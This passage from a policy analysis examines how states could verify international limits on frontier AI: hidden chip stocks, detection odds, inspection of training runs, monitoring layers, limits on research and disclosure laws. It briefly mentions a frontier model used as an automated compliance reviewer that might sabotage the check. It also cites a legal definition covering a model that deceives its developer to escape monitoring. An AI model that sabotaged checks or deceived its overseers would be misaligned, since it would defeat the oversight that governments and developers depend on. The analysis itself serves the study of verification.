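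That stock would quickly become a smaller share of the world's compute if production continued. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents grew at the same rate, there would be 50 million after one year and 125 million after two. A hidden stock of 1 million would fall from 5 percent of the total to 2 percent and then 0.8 percent.

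This is reassuring if the danger comes from falling behind a much larger rival, but less so if it comes from training any model above a fixed limit. A million H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about a month, however many chips other countries had. A halt would also bar most of the world's chips from training frontier models, so a state that cheated with 0.8 percent of them might have the world's largest training project.

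Chips wear out, and a hidden project could not easily replace them. If 10 percent failed each year, a stock of 1 million would shrink to 590,000 after five years. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the remaining chips could do what would have taken about 143 million chips at the start. The hidden stock would thus become more dangerous even as it shrank. Tracking chips therefore works best alongside some slowdown in research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft proposes.

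Waiting also makes the initial search harder. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. That is about twice as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. Google's own chips are probably among the easiest to trace, but if even a few percent of the world's new chips go unrecorded each quarter, the hidden stock will grow until tracking begins. Governments could start keeping these records before they agree on any limit.

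### Enough warning to respond

Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. Wasil and colleagues say verification should give "early and reliable warning signs" and reveal a violation before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. In an AI agreement, that means before a breakout gives the violator the forbidden capability.

The time available to detect a secret project depends on when the cheating begins. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If intelligence agencies had a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret site in any given month, they would have a 92 percent chance of finding it during two years of construction. If the site already existed when the agreement began, they would have only the training run in which to find it. Their chance would then be about 63 percent for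 a run of nine and a half months, but only 10 percent for a run of one month.

The lower the chance of discovery, the larger the penalty needed to deter secret racing. In the low-risk game from the treaty section, a state gained 1.8 by racing secretly while its rival held back. With a 63 percent chance of discovery, a penalty of 2.9 would be enough to deter it. With a 10 percent chance, the penalty would have to exceed 18, nearly twice what the winner of the race receives.

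Inspectors could recover some of the lost time with archived satellite images, which would show construction from before the agreement. An accurate declaration of existing chips on the first day would help even more, because each chip that inspectors located would be unavailable for a short secret run. Setting the limit well below the level believed to be dangerous would also give inspectors more time, since a state that broke the limit would have to keep training to reach that level. But a state could break a lower limit at a smaller site, which might be harder to find.

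Governments must then be willing to act on incomplete evidence. A satellite image of unexplained cooling equipment might justify requesting an inspection, but probably not attacking a nuclear power. An intelligence agency with a spy inside the project might hesitate to share what it knew for fear of exposing the spy. Each week of argument would leave less time to act. Inspectors who reached the site two months before training finished could still demand that its owner shut it down, but within a week of the finish, copies of the model could already be in other buildings, and closing the data centre would not get them back.

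## Whether anyone can check what known data centres and companies are doing

An inspector at a declared data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. To find out, the inspector needs records from the machines, which may contain a company's most valuable secrets or traces of military work. An agreement on AI therefore needs a way to prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

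### Why states resist inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to all kinds of arms control. A state must reveal enough for a rival to see that it is complying, but not so much that the rival learns how to defeat it. In their account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission.

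Coe and Vaynman also built a mathematical model of how much monitoring a deal needs. One state can arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and *G* what the first state gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for future periods, a deal can hold if

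[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose λ is 10 percent, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 40. The chance of detection must then be at least 22 percent. If spying alone gives only a 10 percent chance, the deal needs inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government win a conflict. If that advantage is worth more than the deal, their government will take the information and break the deal.

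In the model, everyone notices a new weapon as soon as it exists. A laboratory could keep a finished AI system secret, which would make cheating safer. If inspectors were no more likely to notice successful work than failed work, the required chance of detection in this example would rise to 30 percent.

The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI cluster falls between the two, because it is a visible industrial plant but the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, because states that would prefer not to race can accept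 imperfect monitoring.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

New technology might let states check more while intruding less, but Daley explains how such gains in transparency can backfire. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) pointed out that research on emerging technology and verification had focused almost entirely on the gains.

Suppose a laboratory reports only the total computing at its site each week. A rival could use AI to combine these totals with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The rival might then work out when large experiments begin, how often equipment fails and when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse it again with better software a few years later.

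The laboratory's government might respond by agreeing to report only monthly totals. But 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the report might arrive after a forbidden run had finished. The rival would then demand more access, and opponents of the agreement could exploit the doubt, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did. More access would revive the original fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

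Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but it is not yet known whether the approach would work against a hostile government. It is more promising for simple answers than for continuous data. A monthly "yes" or "no" reveals at most 12 bits a year, far too little to reconstruct a model or its code.

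### Following one training run

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a company declares a site with 20,000 H100s. The company says half of the chips will train a new model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which will take almost six months, and the other half will serve customers. If the second half secretly joined the training, the run would reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations and break the treaty. Inspectors would therefore have to check that those chips were serving customers.

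Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the training happened as declared, whether the resulting model meets the rules, whether the other chips at the site are being used for anything undeclared, and whether the company or its government has hidden chips elsewhere. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

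Inspectors first count the chips and compare the building with its plans, looking for hidden rooms as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They then install cameras to show whether anyone moves or alters the equipment.

During training, the company saves a copy of the model every hour, along with the code and data it has used since the previous copy. It keeps these files but gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. The company can therefore keep its files secret without being able to rewrite them later.

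The run produces about 4,200 hourly records. Inspectors choose 300 at random, and the company loads the matching files into a separate cluster that both sides guard. The cluster repeats each hour of training and compares its result with the company's. If 1 percent of the records were false, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need ten hours to repeat each hour of work by 10,000 chips, so it could finish all 300 checks in 125 days.

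The comparison can't be exact, because rounding differences can make the same program give slightly different results on different machines. Inspectors have to allow for this, and a company might forge records that fall within the allowance. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests to detect such forgeries.

Even perfect records of the declared run would not show what the other 10,000 chips were doing. Power meters could show whether those chips were working harder than the declared customer traffic required. Devices on the network cables could check for the constant exchange of data that large training runs need. But if these measurements had a 10 percent margin of error, the company could hide the work of 2,000 chips. Over the same period, those 2,000 chips could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is minor under this treaty but 12 times the limit in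 the MIRI draft.

Finally, the guarded cluster tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and releases only a pass or a fail. The commitments prove that the company has supplied the model it trained and not a weaker substitute. The result is only as reliable as the tests, and MIRI says that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

### Six layers of verification

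Baker and colleagues would use their six methods as separate layers, so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make each chip record and sign what it has computed | Hackers or the chip's maker may defeat them |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
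| Physical sensors | Use power and other readings to look for undeclared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage employees to report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Expose inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other state's cooperation | Other countries may not trust the findings |

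Chips with built-in monitoring would give the most precise information. Some chips already have "secure boot", which allows only approved system software to run. Some also support confidential computing, which lets an agreed program analyse data without showing it to the other party. But engineers designed these features to protect against ordinary commercial threats. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each country to trust chips that the other had designed.

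Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can make them simple and both sides can take samples apart. Governments might still need millions of them, roughly one per chip if they wanted small margins of error.

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for the first version of Gemini, so a secret violation at that scale would have many possible witnesses. That protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work.

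### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme built around a neutral data centre. The parties would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could read the data inside. Narrow-purpose devices at each company's site would produce commitments like those in the example above. The company would later send the underlying files to the neutral centre, where programs approved by both sides would check them and release only the result.

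The neutral centre would also protect the inspecting government's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

One way to produce the commitments is to use the confidential computing features that leading chips already have, and the other is to record all the traffic with new networking equipment. A treaty could use both, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two unrelated systems. Harack and colleagues designed the scheme to work even if developers can train large models across many small sites and armies use the same kinds of chips.

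They also estimated which agreements states could verify in 2025, and which would be possible after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies through computer monitoring | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

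The last row matters for the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Even a precise published rule about human control of weapons would be among the hardest to verify, because weapons move and armies keep their workings secret.

The five-year estimate covers the whole system. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. Baker and colleagues give no timetable, but their list of unsolved problems makes a few months look optimistic for the strongest network taps, which need changes to equipment that manufacturers package with the chips.

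The two groups also disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues think a complete programme of whistleblowing or interviews could in principle verify an agreement by itself, though they are unsure how reliable it would be. Harack and colleagues would use such methods mainly to supplement others. Harack and colleagues' caution is more convincing for an authoritarian state, which can threaten its employees' families. But methods that depend on people may be the only ones available if governments have to act within a year.

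Some of the technology has worked in a small trial. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to the others. Harack thinks companies could use this approach widely now for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep secrets from a determined American or Chinese intelligence agency. All the participants wanted the trial to succeed, so it was a much easier test than catching a state that was trying to cheat.

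Larger trials need money and equipment. Baker and colleagues found that one family of monitoring devices received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, and that a funder expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related work in 2025. In August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) was still urging the US government to set up hardware testbeds and arrange for a fully verifiable data centre to be built. If five years of serious effort began then, it would end in 2031.

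### What compute records miss

Even perfect records of how much computing a company had used would not show how capable its models had become, because better algorithms can get more capability from the same amount of computing. A company can also get more from an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem. Daley gives this as a reason not to treat training compute as a permanent measure of danger.

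Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a piece of software in 2 percent of its attempts, and can check whether each attempt has succeeded. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. A company could therefore gain a dangerous ability by running the model more times, without any new training. To detect this, inspectors would have to monitor how the company used its models as well as how it trained them.

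Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from reaching a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more modest than a halt, which would also have to limit research, as the draft treaty does.

### Checking research

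Aaron Scher of MIRI, the lead author of the draft treaty, has catalogued 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, divides them into four groups:

- Eight are for finding or discouraging secret projects, and include whistleblowing, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are for known AI companies and other high-risk organisations. Among them are code reviews, resident auditors and advance registration of research plans.
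- Five monitor what declared chips are doing.
- Three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms or data from being developed or spreading.

Research needs much less computing power than a frontier training run. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would require anyone to register.

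Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. Scher therefore recommends checking every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm, but the team could not run it in the world's largest data centres without revealing it.

Scher considers automated review the most promising way to check known companies. An AI system would read the company's code and experiment logs and alert human inspectors only when it found a possible violation. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it. They would also need to trust the system, which might be a frontier model with a reason to sabotage the check.

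Scher guesses that banning the research would cut worldwide effort to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. The remaining research would be harder to control if AI systems could do it without human experts. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there would be no famous scientists to watch. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for limits on research.

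Scher notes that whistleblower programmes carry little risk of the political abuse that the draft treaty's powers could lead to, but that more intrusive methods would need careful limits.

### What the law reveals about internal models

Governments have not agreed to any of this monitoring, so outsiders now depend on national and state laws and on what companies choose to disclose. Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and use some of them to help build the next generation. Testing a public product may therefore reveal little about a laboratory's strongest models.

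California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. A company must publish a detailed report on a model only when it releases the model, so it does not have to disclose that an internal model exists.

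Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. The Hugging Face break-in would not clearly qualify. Under the Act, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the break-in. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

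New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

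The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that plans to do so must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so most of these duties would not apply to an American company that used a model privately for its own research.

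These laws can still influence companies elsewhere, since most frontier developers operate in California and sell in Europe. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its law to affect AI governance around the world. However, the laws mostly require companies to describe their own assessments, and a regulator can't easily tell from a summary alone whether the assessment was any good.

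### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators can learn more if they work inside a company. Harack reports that developers generally give them only "black box" access, which means they can query a model but can't examine its weights, training data or algorithms. Amodei has promised evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, which would let them use unreleased models, read experiment results and ask researchers how much of their work AI now does.

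Employee-level access may not cover everything, since companies often restrict model weights and their most sensitive projects to a few people. A confidentiality agreement may also limit what an evaluator can tell the public or a government. And if the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, as Scher notes, and a plant's owner can't remove them at will.

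In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the most advanced models could do, or whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but had not published it, so outsiders couldn't judge the tests either.

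### Disclosing AI's role in AI research

Some proposals would make companies report how far they have automated AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers send the federal government confidential quarterly reports with figures that auditors could check and a description of how people oversee the work. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days.

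A useful report might give the share of code changes that no person had reviewed, or the share of experiments that an AI system had both chosen and run. These figures would help show whether AI is speeding up its own development, and therefore whether a small lead might compound. They would need careful definitions, because a company could truthfully say that a person had approved every change even if an employee had approved 500 in an hour without reading them.

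Fist and colleagues propose that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage those risks. A separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the quarterly reports as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models, but the reports would be much less useful to Beijing.

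### What a foreign government could learn

Domestic disclosure and international verification have different audiences. Most of the useful information about American laboratories goes, or would go, to American officials.

| Information | Who receives it | What China's government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Everyone | The company's stated policy |
| Summary of risks from internal models | California officials | Nothing, unless someone shares or steals it |
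| Findings of outside evaluators | The company, and perhaps the public | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Proposed reports on automated research | US federal officials | Nothing, unless Washington shares them |

Even if Washington shared these reports with Beijing, Chinese officials might suspect it of leaving out anything that showed an American lead. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese reports. China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave a similar gap, because they exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

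Evaluators trusted by both governments could help close this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Such staff might also work inside American and Chinese laboratories and answer only a few agreed questions, such as whether a company had trained a model above the limit. Fist and colleagues recommend using the US-China dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. This would give the dialogue a concrete task before either side had accepted a limit.

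Companies could also start preserving evidence now by lodging cryptographic commitments for their large training runs with a foreign or neutral body. The commitments would reveal almost nothing at the time, but inspectors under a later agreement could check the original files against them to confirm that nobody had altered the files since. The commitments wouldn't expose a run that a company had left out, so inspectors would still need chip counts and power records to show that the declared runs accounted for all the computing at the site.
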